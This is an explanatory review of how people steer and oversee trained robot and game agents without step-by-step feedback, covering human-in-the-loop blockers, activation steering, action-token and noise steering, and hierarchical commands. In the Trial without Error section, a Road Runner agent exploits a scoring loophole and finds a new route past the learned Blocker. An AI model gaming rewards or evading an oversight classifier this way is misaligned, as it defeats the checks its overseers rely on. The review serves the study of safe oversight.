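# Steering trained AI agents without constant feedback, and whether non-experts can keep them safe

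## What it means to steer a trained agent without step-by-step feedback

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach an objective. Household robots, self-driving cars and programs that operate a web browser are all agents. Steering a trained agent means influencing what it does after it has learned how to act. A person can do this by judging or correcting every action, or, with less effort, by stating a goal, setting a rule or answering a question and leaving the many small actions in between to the agent. The second approach is appealing partly because it might let people without specialist training direct capable machines and still keep them safe.

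### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training agents by trial and error. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop over time steps. At step t, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores that state. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. For example, a designer who wants a robot to clear tables might award it one point for each plate that reaches the dishwasher. The robot's movements are more or less random at first, and training makes the movements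 that led to points more likely.

Many recent robots learn by imitation instead. Engineers record people moving the robot by remote control and fit the policy to the recordings. Either way, the result is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A policy is frozen once its weights no longer change. A person can still steer a frozen policy by changing its inputs, altering its internal computation as it runs, or choosing which of its outputs take effect.

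### High-level commands and per-step feedback

Suppose someone tells a robot to clear the table but leave the glasses. This is a high-level command because it governs every reach, grasp and lift for the next several minutes. With per-step feedback, they would instead watch each movement and approve, score or replace it. For example, they might approve lowering the gripper but reject closing it around a wine glass.

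*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot close to this example, controlled by two models. The upper model takes in camera images and the person's words and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup". The lower one, a vision-language-action model, turns images and that instruction into movements. The upper model runs again after one second, or at once if the person speaks, while the lower one produces movements much faster. In tests, people asked the robot to clear only the trash and not the dishes, and interrupted it with remarks such as "leave it alone". A version without the upper model often went back to clearing everything. When an expert typed the short instructions in place of the upper model, the lower one carried them out almost without fault, which suggests that the system's main weakness was working out what the person meant rather than handling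 the plates.

Robots are still far from doing this reliably in an arbitrary home. In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated households on four open-ended jobs, including tidying a room. The best system averaged 15.4 out of 100 for progress, and reached 42.5 with explicit instructions for a particular task. The agents often chose sensible subtasks but got stuck carrying them out, so a good command doesn't guarantee that the job gets done.

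### Why constant feedback does not scale

Early work on human oversight mostly concerned agents that were still learning. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described a person who stands between the agent and its environment and can change what the agent observes, which of its actions take effect, and what reward it receives. They also showed that this person can be useful without judging actions perfectly. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most β, and they forbid only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. Then the best action is always allowed, and every allowed action is worth at most 4β less than the best, though these losses can add up over many steps. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues used programs in place of people, because a real person would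 face a huge workload and slow the training down.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had people oversee an agent and measured how much human time this took. They defined one outcome as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: letting the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers served as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The overseers needed no skill at the games because the researchers had chosen catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment.

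The team trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer, using each decision to block or not block as a training example. They set its threshold low to avoid missing a catastrophe, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions. The Blocker then replaced the overseer for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

This worked completely in Pong and Space Invaders, where the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had deliberately trained to seek the forbidden zone. Penalties alone were less effective. An agent that was penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never fully stopped causing them, because continued learning kept weakening what it had learned about avoiding them. In Pong, a fully competent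 agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped when the researchers froze the weights and made the agent always take its most probable action, which is a point in favour of frozen policies, at least in a game as simple as Pong.

In Road Runner, the first Blocker eventually failed. The game has a loophole that lets an agent replay part of the first level and collect more points by dying at the right moment. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. Nothing in the Blocker's training data resembled this scene, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained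 the Blocker. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame, which is one fiftieth of the rate without oversight but still short of the goal of zero.

For the cost of scaling up, Saunders and colleagues gave a simple formula:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, and an agent new to the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations. The Blocker needed 120 examples, so the overseer had to watch for roughly four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of unbroken watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that agents are slow to reach, the estimate was at least a year.

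Each necessary block takes even more watching time once an agent is trained. At 0.8 seconds per observation, someone watching the competent Pong agent would wait about 22 hours between necessary blocks, and few people could stay alert for that long. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, name fatigue, delay and cost as the limits on human supervision of robot training. Attentive people can also make poor corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports on eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, who corrected simulated robots during training. Depending on the person and task, their action was better than the robot's own in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

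Automation has since taken over much of this work. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks with a learned helper that decides when to step in. People controlled 0.77 per cent of the training steps, compared with 54 per cent under a standard method that relies on a human operator, and average success rose from 84 to 90 per cent. A person still stood by to override the arm in unsafe states. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also points out that takeovers can fall while total oversight rises, because human effort moves into demonstrations, audits and approvals.

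### Before, during and on request

Without judging each step, a person can still steer an agent on three occasions. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a home robot that allows for all three. The robot has standing rules before any instruction arrives, such as never to carry out an instruction that creates a foreseeable injury hazard. A resident gives it commands while it works. The robot can also ask the user a question or refuse, just as it can pour or clean.

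The householder with the glasses could give the robot a rule, such as "never pick up anything made of glass". A rule takes effort once and covers every later dinner, even when nobody remembers to mention glasses, but the householder has to foresee the cases. This rule would also make the robot leave the glass salad bowl on the table. A command fits the evening at hand, and the person can revise it on the spot if they are there and paying attention. Answering a question from the robot takes the least effort, since the robot has already narrowed the problem down to, say, whether a jam jar with wine in it counts as a glass. But the robot has to recognise its own doubt, so it won't ask about the jar if it is fully confident that the jar is rubbish.

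### Safe bounds and the level of safety

A safe bound is a limit that the agent must respect however much reward it could earn by crossing it. In the usual mathematical form, given by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, the agent has a cost as well as a reward, and some measure of that cost must stay below a threshold ε. If the cost is broken glasses, the bound can apply to the average number broken per dinner, to the probability of breaking more than some number in one evening, or to every moment, for instance as a cap on grip force. The choice of measure affects which robots pass. A robot that breaks ten glasses at one dinner in a thousand, and none at the others, breaks an average of one glass per hundred dinners. It would satisfy an average bound set at that figure but fail a strict bound on the probability of a bad evening.

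The level of safety is the rate of harmful outcomes, measured afterwards and compared with a named baseline. By this measure, the Road Runner agent was far safer than the same kind of agent without oversight, but it still exceeded the bound of zero deaths.

The right baseline depends on the concern. Comparing the steered agent with the agent alone shows whether human steering makes things worse, comparing it with the person alone shows whether the agent makes things worse, and comparing it with an agent steered by an expert shows what is lost when someone less skilled steers. The same results can show that human steering doesn't make things worse without answering the other two questions.

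*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear case, although its powered wheelchair follows a conventional route planner rather than a learned policy. Twenty-one adults without impairments, 95 per cent of whom had never used a wheelchair, drove an obstacle course twice in each of three modes. There were 158 collisions when the chair drove itself, 27 when the person steered by joystick, and 18 when the two shared control. Shared control therefore had almost 90 per cent fewer collisions than the chair driving itself. For someone whose alternative is an ordinary powered chair, the relevant comparison is with joystick steering. Shared control had a third fewer collisions than the joystick, but the difference was too small for the study to distinguish from chance (p = 0.126). Every participant also drove the shared mode last, after practising in the others, which may account for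 some of the difference. No experienced wheelchair users took part, so how they would have done is unknown.

The same split appears with learned robots when the measure is task success instead of harm. *SAPS* (2026) reports that, in simulated trials with 14 participants, the robot succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time on its own and 44 per cent of the time when people operated it remotely. The best of three ways of combining the robot's control with the person's succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Another succeeded 44 per cent of the time, which was about five times the robot's own rate but no improvement on remote operation.

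*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. In a successor review covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. Combinations scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and, where experiments had also tested the AI alone, 0.35 below the better of the two. These figures concern performance, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with physical danger, but they show that a combination can easily look successful when it is compared only with people alone.

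### Two kinds of non-expert

A non-expert may lack training in machine learning or skill in the task itself, and these are largely independent. A licensed driver who steers a driving agent is a non-expert only in the first sense, because she may not know how the policy works but can recognise a dangerous gap in traffic. A machine-learning engineer on a first visit to a warehouse may understand the policy but not the work. Robot designers have long relied on this distinction. *LEADOR* (2021) reserves the term "domain expert" for people such as therapists, shop owners and teachers, who know the application and teach the robot its behaviour without being roboticists. Findings about one group may not apply to the other. For example, licensed drivers may judge well when to brake, but that is little evidence of how people who have never driven would manage.

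The "non-experts" in published studies often seem unlike the general public. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) calls participants "non-experts" if they had no experience of programming robots, but all 40 were university students and 65 per cent studied engineering or computer science. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The 11 "novices" had little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations, and they stepped in earlier than the others, but all 27 participants were staff or doctoral students at an Australian research agency or university. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies of human-robot interaction and found that 504 gave no information about how familiar participants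 were with computers or robots, so readers cannot judge their expertise. Only 14 explicitly included novices, infrequent users or people who had never used such technology.

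## Steering a trained policy by changing its internal activity

A neural network computes its output through layers of small units, each of which passes a number to the next layer. Someone who knows what a unit does can change a trained policy's behaviour without retraining it by overwriting that unit's number while the network runs. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, used this idea to let people steer simulated cars and walking robots from a keyboard. They took it from neuroscience, where electrically stimulating different areas of a primate's motor cortex produces different movements. Their networks are far smaller than today's robot models, and researchers now find and use such controls in other ways, but the original procedure is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

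### Finding the unit that makes a robot turn

For example, a simulated four-legged robot may have learned to walk forward over bumpy ground without being trained to turn on command. A user now wants one key to turn it left and another to turn it right, so the attribute to control is yaw, the direction the robot's body faces. The robot's policy has four layers of 256 units, or 1,024 in all.

Li and colleagues first let the policy run for five episodes without interfering. At every time step they record the output of each unit and the robot's movements, including its yaw, speed and tilt. This gives one series of numbers for each unit and one for each movement attribute.

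They then turn every series into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly each frequency is present at each moment. To do this, they slide a window of 64 time steps along the series, 16 steps at a time, and apply a Fourier transform within each window. If F(d, ω) is the result for window d and frequency ω, the spectrogram is

S(d, ω) = |F(d, ω)|²

Squaring the size throws away the phase, meaning whether one wave runs ahead of another. A unit that has the same rhythm as the robot's turning therefore still matches it if its peaks come slightly earlier. The frequency discrepancy between a unit and yaw is the distance between their spectrograms:

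D(unit, yaw) = √( sum over all d and ω of [S_unit(d, ω) − S_yaw(d, ω)]² )

The researchers compute D for all 1,024 units in each of the five episodes and pick the unit with the smallest average:

yaw unit = the unit with the smallest (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅) / 5

They call a unit chosen in this way a motor primitive, because activating it should change one aspect of movement.

They still need to know which way to push it. For this they find the frequency at which yaw varies most strongly and measure p, the average phase difference between the unit and yaw at that frequency. The sign comes from

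ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

If the unit and yaw rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a positive output should increase yaw. If one peaks when the other is at its lowest, p is π and ρ is −1, so increasing yaw takes a negative output. When they are a quarter of a cycle apart, ρ is 0 and the formula gives no direction. The value to write into the unit is v = c × ρ, where c sets the strength. The researchers usually choose c by trying several values and watching what the robot does.

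One key sets the yaw unit to v and another sets it to −v. The unit stays at that value until the person presses a different key or a preset time runs out. A separate key returns the robot to its default behaviour. The value affects how fast yaw changes, so holding it keeps the robot turning rather than pointing it in a particular direction.

Some behaviours need several units at once. The two-legged robot Cassie had learned only to move forward. To make it do a back flip, Li and colleagues activate the units for height, pitch and knee force and, if necessary, another to cancel sideways roll. They set the stopping time by hand, because otherwise the robot would go on flipping.

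A matching rhythm is only a correlation. A walking robot's heading, tilt and knee forces may all follow its stride, so the closest match could be a unit that has little to do with turning. Overwriting the unit's activity tests whether it controls turning. In one such test, an automatic controller adjusted the yaw unit of a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, to reach a series of target headings. This was about as precise as using the robot's ordinary steering input, though the robot responded slightly more slowly. But this policy had learned to follow turning commands in training, so we would expect something inside it to control turning. The back flip is more surprising, although it was demonstrated without being measured.

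### Five licensed drivers on harder roads

The main safety evidence comes from a driving simulator. Li and colleagues trained agents on 50 maps with about two other cars per map and no obstacles. They then tested the agents on 20 unfamiliar maps with about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people helped the agents by pressing keys that made the car brake or change lane. All five held driving licences, so they were not novices at the task. The researchers do not report whether they had any training in machine learning.

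A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination. Collisions did not end the drive, but each time step in contact with a vehicle, obstacle or pavement added 1 to the cost. In the full-takeover condition, the person worked the steering and throttle while in control. The test covered agents trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

| Who drives | Steps with human input per drive | Collision cost per drive | Success |
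|---|---|---|---|
| Person throughout | 406 | 0.47 | 95% |
| PPO agent alone | 0 | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO agent, full takeover when needed | 31 | 0.32 | 92% |
| PPO agent, person triggers units | 2.6 | 0.05 | 95% |
| SAC agent alone | 0 | 5.75 | 75% |
| SAC agent, full takeover when needed | 27 | 0.42 | 90% |
| SAC agent, person triggers units | 2.9 | 0.80 | 95% |

Triggering units in the PPO agent cut the collision cost by almost 99 per cent compared with the agent alone, to well below that of a person driving the whole way. The person triggering units gave input on a twelfth as many steps as in a full takeover.

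How safe the steered SAC agent looks depends on the baseline. Triggering its units removed 86 per cent of the collision cost of the agent alone, but the remaining cost was nearly twice that of a full takeover and also higher than that of a person driving unaided. Two variants of the PPO network, one deeper and one with a different type of unit, had costs of 0.48 and 0.35, close to the unaided driver's 0.47. Only one of the four steered agents was therefore much safer than a licensed driver, and the experiment doesn't show why.

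The sample is also small. Five people on 20 maps make about 100 drives per condition, so the difference between 92 and 95 per cent success is about three drives. A cost of 0.05 is five time steps of contact across all 100 drives. For the SAC agent, the standard deviations across repetitions were 0.32 for full takeover and 0.14 for triggered units, so even the gap between 0.42 and 0.80 is uncertain.

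It is also unclear how much the units themselves contributed, because no condition gave people ordinary brake and lane-change buttons connected to a conventional controller. Such buttons might have worked just as well, since much of the benefit probably came from a licensed driver who could see a cone ahead and knew when to brake. Policy Dissection adds a way to find such controls in a network that nobody designed to have them.

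### A walking robot that cannot see

Li and colleagues also gave the four-legged robot from the yaw example a harder test in a simulated forest, where it could sense its own joints and tilt but not its surroundings. Alone, it covered an average forward distance of 6.55. When people steered it around the trees with the keys for turning and stopping, it covered 16.94, about 2.6 times as far. A robot that had a camera and was trained in the forest covered 18.64. Human steering made up most of the difference in distance, but these figures don't show how often the robot fell or hit something.

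Some participants found this robot harder to work with than the car, and some hadn't considered how the terrain would affect its posture. Stopping seems safe to someone who drives a car, but if this robot is pitching forward on a downhill slope, an abrupt stop can tip it over. The researchers had anticipated part of the problem and made the stop key also activate a pitch unit, but people still had to use it cautiously. The researchers concluded that people should know the task beforehand, which limits what untrained users can do with the keys.

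Li and colleagues also say that their method has no theoretical guarantee of safety, and that conflict between the person and the AI could create new risks. The procedure does not check whether a command is sensible before the network carries it out.

### Finding units by the words they promote

Policy Dissection was designed for small networks that receive a list of measurements. The vision-language-action models that now control many robots have billions of weights and work from camera images. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted the idea to these models by selecting units according to the words they promote instead of the rhythms of their activity. These models begin as models of images and text, and many of their units still relate to recognisable concepts after robot training. Each unit adds a fixed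 vector to the network's internal state, scaled by the unit's activation, that makes some words more likely as output. The researchers grouped units that promote words such as "fast", "slow", "up" or "low", and held the activations in each group at a constant value while the robot worked.

In simulation, the "fast" units produced movements about 28 per cent larger on average than the "slow" ones. On a real robot arm, the "low" units lowered the arm's path and the "slow" units shortened its steps, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. The speed results were only predictions, because the arm carried out the unsteered movements while the researchers calculated what the steered versions would have been. Randomly chosen units had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the units' meanings matter. However, Häon and colleagues found that the same unit can mean different things in different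 models and tasks, and that a group for "slow" may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". The label on a key would not show a user these differences.

Changing a policy's internal activity too strongly can make it fail almost every time. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) applied a strong constant setting to ten movement-related units in a policy controlling a simulated arm. Average task success fell from 71.37 per cent to 27.37 per cent when they tried to raise the arm's path, and to 1.8 per cent when they tried to speed the arm up. In one task, the arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was meant to go into. The setting meant to increase speed made the arm slower on two of the four groups of tasks.

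Babu and colleagues then used a controller that adjusts the setting at every step according to how the arm is moving. This restored the success rate to between 71 and 76 per cent. But on these tasks the best controller kept the average speed within 2 per cent of its unsteered value, so it avoided the drop in success partly by steering very little. It did better on a separate set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, where average speed rose by 26 per cent and the success rate rose from 40 to 48.9 per cent. The controller must be trained separately for each task, which removes some of the appeal of steering a policy without retraining it.

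### Key presses as action tokens

Another approach changes the model's output while it is being generated, instead of changing the units. Some robot models generate a short stretch of movement as a sequence of discrete symbols called action tokens, much as a language model generates text. In the model π0-FAST, the early tokens describe the overall motion and later ones add detail. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) describes a method called Token Steering that uses this order. When a person presses the key for "left", the method converts a leftward movement into tokens and places the first few at the start of the sequence. The model then generates the rest based on the camera images, the instruction and the tokens already there.

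The number of injected tokens determines how control is divided between those tokens and the model. Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot only to pick up "the block", and used the tokens to indicate a direction. With one injected token, the robot chose the intended block in 38 per cent of trials, little better than the 25 per cent expected by chance. With two, it chose the intended block every time. With six, it did so in 94 per cent of trials, but the arm took a less direct route and often overshot the block because the model had less room to refine the movement. Tokens injected later in the sequence had less influence on the robot's choice.

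Seven users then tried the method on a real arm, after up to three practice trials per task. Chan and Kao do not describe the users' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether they were non-experts in either sense. The first task was to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Steering raised the success rate from 10 per cent for the robot alone to 72.5 per cent, and cut the median time from 74 to 42 seconds. In a second task, users helped the robot swap two sponges using a spare plate. Each of the three moves earned a third of the score, which rose from 16.7 to 93.8 per cent. The robot alone never completed a swap, because the model has no memory of what it has already moved.

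Chan and Kao also noticed that the robot closed the drawer gently, although every key press called for the same fixed speed. They suggest that purely manual control with these keys would have been harsher. This is plausible, because the model can still adjust the motion to what it sees. Their comparison with the robot alone shows that people helped it finish the job, but they didn't test manual control, so we don't know whether the combination is safer.

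### Steering directions and the motions a policy already has

The most recent method works on a different kind of model, which starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a chunk of actions, typically about a second of motion. Many of these models repeatedly make the same mistake, such as reaching for a familiar cup when the instruction mentions a plate. Changing the initial noise rarely helps, because the model turns almost any noise into the same reach. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) instead apply a small push at every refinement step in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*.

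Inside the model, each action in the chunk has its own internal vector, also called an action token, though here it is a list of numbers and not a discrete symbol. The method adds a weighted sum of 64 fixed offsets, or steering directions, to these vectors:

h ← h + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₆₄b₆₄

Here h stands for the action tokens, each b is a direction and each α is its strength. The researchers train the offsets to have consistent effects across scenes and to differ from one another, without labels for what each one does. They then measure how each offset moves the gripper. To steer the robot, a person clicks on an object in the camera image or presses direction keys, or a vision-language model picks the target. The software chooses the strengths that bring the gripper closest to the target.

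On a real arm, the average score across ten tasks rose from 32 to 79 per cent, with a partial success counted as half. Counting only full successes, it rose from 28 to 67 per cent. An author marked the trials knowing which method was in use. The targets came from people in some trials and a vision-language model in others, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a newcomer would steer. In simulation, the method did harm where the policy had been doing well. When only the wording of the instruction changed, the method lowered success from 96.4 to 84.1 per cent.

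Gökmen and colleagues prove that such steering can only reweight motions the policy already has. If p(a) is the probability density of an action chunk a without steering, the density with steering is

p_steered(a) = p(a) × f(a)

The proof compares the steered and unsteered densities along a steered path from noise to action. Both start from the same noise, so their ratio starts at 1. Steering changes the logarithm of this ratio by a total of log f(a), which the proof assumes is finite. The factor f(a) is therefore finite too, so an action with zero density before steering still has zero density afterward. Suppose a policy reaches for the cup 999 times in 1,000 and for the plate once. Steering can make it usually reach for the plate, but cannot make it throw the plate if it had no chance of doing so before.

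The result also requires the refinement to be continuous and reversible, and the strengths to be fixed before the noise is drawn. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the real software, which takes a limited number of steps, or the better-performing version of the method, which chooses strengths that depend on the noise. In a numerical check with a near-continuous sampler and fixed strengths, the formula accounted for 99.98 per cent of the variation in how steering changed the log-density of 48 action chunks.

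### Why reweighting does not make steering safe

This does not guarantee safety, because steering can make a policy routinely produce motions that it would otherwise practically never make, even if it learned only from sensible demonstrations. Such motions are very unlikely without steering, but their probability is not zero. The random noise gives every starting point some density, however small, and a smooth reversible process passes this on to every action it can reach. In the numerical check, steering typically changed the density of a chunk by a factor of about 10^727.

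The policy's usual motions can also be harmful. In two of Gökmen and colleagues' examples, the unsteered robot knocks over cups. Reweighting could make such motions more common, and a mistaken click sends the gripper to the wrong place. The result also covers only one chunk at a time, while accidents often come from a series of individually unremarkable movements.

Token Steering lacks even this limit, because it inserts its tokens whether or not the model would have chosen them. Chan and Kao checked that the model still generates varied movements after an injection, but varied movements can still cause collisions. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers a frozen model through its instructions alone. It addresses harm more directly by bounding how often steering makes things worse, provided that conditions resemble those used for calibration. Ruling out particular harmful outcomes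 requires a separate safety layer that checks what commands would cause.

### Few inputs and little attention

In Policy Dissection, people steering the car pressed a key on only 2.6 steps per drive. A person driving the whole way needed about 406 steps, so if the steered drives were about as long, people pressed a key on fewer than one step in a hundred. They spent the other steps watching the road and deciding that nothing was needed, and the 2.6 figure leaves out that supervision. Choosing when to give a high-level command can take as much vigilance as giving feedback at every step.

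The newer methods differ in how much watching they require. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026), which steers through the initial noise, the operator presses a key, the robot carries out some or all of a short chunk of actions, and the system then prompts the operator again. Gökmen and colleagues' direction keys also work one chunk at a time. Token Steering users pressed keys in short bursts, and in the sponge task, which took a median of 134 seconds, they also had to remember where each sponge belonged. Clicking on an object requires less watching because one click can guide the robot's whole approach, but someone still has to notice if the robot grasps the wrong thing.

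Counting inputs therefore measures a person's manual effort. To measure attention, researchers could give the person a second task, record how long they can look away before the collision rate rises, or run the test for several hours. The driving test was short and full of hazards, which probably made it easy to stay alert. A better agent would need help less often, so its supervisor would find it harder to stay ready, as with the competent Pong agent.

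## Steering by subtasks, words and sketches

Someone who steers a robot with a "left" key has to press it at every left turn. They can look away for longer if one command covers a whole subtask, such as fetching the plates. Robots that accept such commands usually work on two levels, as *Hi Robot* does. A person or a model picks a subtask or goal, and a trained policy carries it out until it ends.

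### Options and where they end

Reinforcement learning researchers call a subtask with its own policy an option. It has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option can start.
- π is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s.

For "put the plate in the dishwasher", the initiation set I might contain every state in which the robot is holding a plate and the dishwasher door is open. The termination probability β would be 1 once the plate is in the rack and 0 before that.

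People seem to think in these units without training. In *Learning Options through Human Interaction*, Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz had ten volunteers from a university campus play either Taxi or Pac-Man one move at a time. The volunteers then proposed a few new buttons, called options, that would make winning easier and faster. All the Pac-Man players wanted buttons for going to the nearest food, going to the nearest power pellet and avoiding ghosts. Six of the ten then taught the computer such options by answering yes-or-no questions about what each one depended on and playing out examples. This took about 20 minutes in Pac-Man. The computer then needed 60 seconds to plan a strategy, compared with 600 using single moves, and its average score fell only from 1,890 to 1,790. With options found by an algorithm, planning took 120 seconds and the average score was 1,442.

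The weak point was β, the end condition. Pac-Man rarely finished "go to the nearest food" because a ghost would approach and it had to switch to escaping. A person who gives a command and looks away relies on the end condition to interrupt it when a ghost approaches. Similarly, the end condition for "clear the table" should make a robot stop if a child reaches for a plate, even though nobody thinks of that as part of clearing a table.

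### A robot model that takes six kinds of command

When the low level is a vision-language-action model, the option is usually a written instruction. It has no explicit start or end condition and stays in force until the high level replaces it. In *Hi Robot*, the weak point was working out what people meant. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, where the high level has identified the right step but the low level cannot interpret the command. In one example, a robot told to fetch a hammer reaches for a mushroom. The high level may detect the mistake, but if it can only name subtasks, it has to repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot makes the same mistake again.

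Their lower-level model accepts six kinds of command:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- single motions, such as "move left" or "open gripper"
- traces, which list points in the camera image for the gripper to follow
- points, which mark where an object or place is in the image
- combinations, such as moving left from one point to the carrot at another.

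Chen and colleagues built the training data entirely from an existing collection of robot recordings with 38,000 ordinary task labels. Software extracted the robot's motions, tracked the relevant objects through each video and located the gripper. A language model then divided each recording into subtasks and rewrote every subtask as commands of all six kinds. This produced 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual label for each frame, so the robot's model learned to connect the same movement with many descriptions.

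To find out how much these commands could achieve, the researchers had a person issue them. The person could type any command and click on the image to fill in positions, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't drive the arm by hand. The robot succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the person was limited to one kind of command, single motions worked best overall, while points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects that the model couldn't recognise by name. Every kind worked better than the ordinary task label. Chen and colleagues call this person an "oracle", so the result is closer to the upper limit than to what a newcomer would achieve.

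Models also did well when they gave the commands instead of a person. An upper model trained to explain each step before giving a command beat five other systems, including ordinary versions of the two robot models the researchers built on. On longer tasks, an off-the-shelf model made more progress when it could choose among all the kinds of command than when it could only name subtasks. All these results concern task completion, and damage was not one of the outcomes measured.

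When told to "move left", the robot tends to move left towards an object, because leftward movements in its training data usually did. This makes short commands surprisingly effective, but it can also be unsafe. A person who says "move left" to get the gripper away from a wine glass could send it to the next glass.

A person can also change the order of the subtasks. In *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) extract a map of a task's phases from demonstrations. If the user wants the red cube picked up first, for example, a vision-language model turns this preference into a formal rule. The software then removes every route through the map that breaks the rule, along with the recorded movements that belong to those routes. The low-level controller stays unchanged. The robot followed such preferences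 70.9 per cent of the time in simulation and 92.5 per cent on real hardware.

### Drawing on the camera image

An exact path is hard to describe in words. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a person draw a line or mark a point on the camera image, or give a rough direction. The system turns this hint into a draft movement, which the frozen policy then refines.

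A line on a flat image doesn't show depth, timing or the angle of the gripper, so a small model has to fill these in. The researchers trained it on 500 recordings of a robot arm moving around without a particular task. For each moment, software drew the path the gripper took next, as if a person had sketched it in advance. The software also shifted and rescaled the drawings at random, since people draw imprecisely.

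Like Gökmen and colleagues' method, this works with policies that refine random noise into actions. Instead of starting from pure noise, the system blends the draft with noise and lets the policy clean up the result:

z = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

When γ is 0, the robot carries out the draft exactly. When γ is 1, nothing of the draft remains and the policy decides alone. In between, the policy pulls the draft towards movements it has learned. A sketch often describes more than one chunk of motion, so the system keeps using it while raising γ. For chunk m after the sketch, counting from 0,

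γ = min(k₀ + m × Δk, N) / N

where N is the number of refinement steps, k₀ is the starting level and Δk is the increase per chunk. Suppose N is 10 and both k₀ and Δk are 2. Then γ is 0.2 for the first chunk, 0.4 for the next, and 1 from the fifth chunk onward, when the policy is on its own again.

In practice, this handover was too abrupt, because even a few refinement steps can change a movement a great deal. Zou and colleagues therefore run the policy's refinement backwards from the draft to find noise that would lead back to it, and mix that with fresh random noise:

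noise = √(1 − ρ²) × reversed noise + ρ × random noise

The reversed part keeps the movement close to the sketch, and the random part lets the policy's learned behavior return as γ grows. Together they make the transition roughly linear.

In the main test, a robot arm had to take bread from a bowl and put it in a pot, the left slot of a toaster or the right slot. All three targets had the same written description in training, so written instructions could not distinguish them. The researchers steered three different policies towards each target in turn.

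| Policy | Task progress alone | Progress when steered, lowest to highest target | Average interventions | Interventions the robot followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 72.4–89.8% | 2.4–3.0 | 99.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | 46.5% | 58.0–71.3% | 3.5–4.8 | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 52.3–62.3% | 2.7–3.2 | 100% |

FastWAM moved in the indicated direction every time but made only 52 to 62 per cent progress, so a high rate of following commands is weak evidence that the task will be completed.

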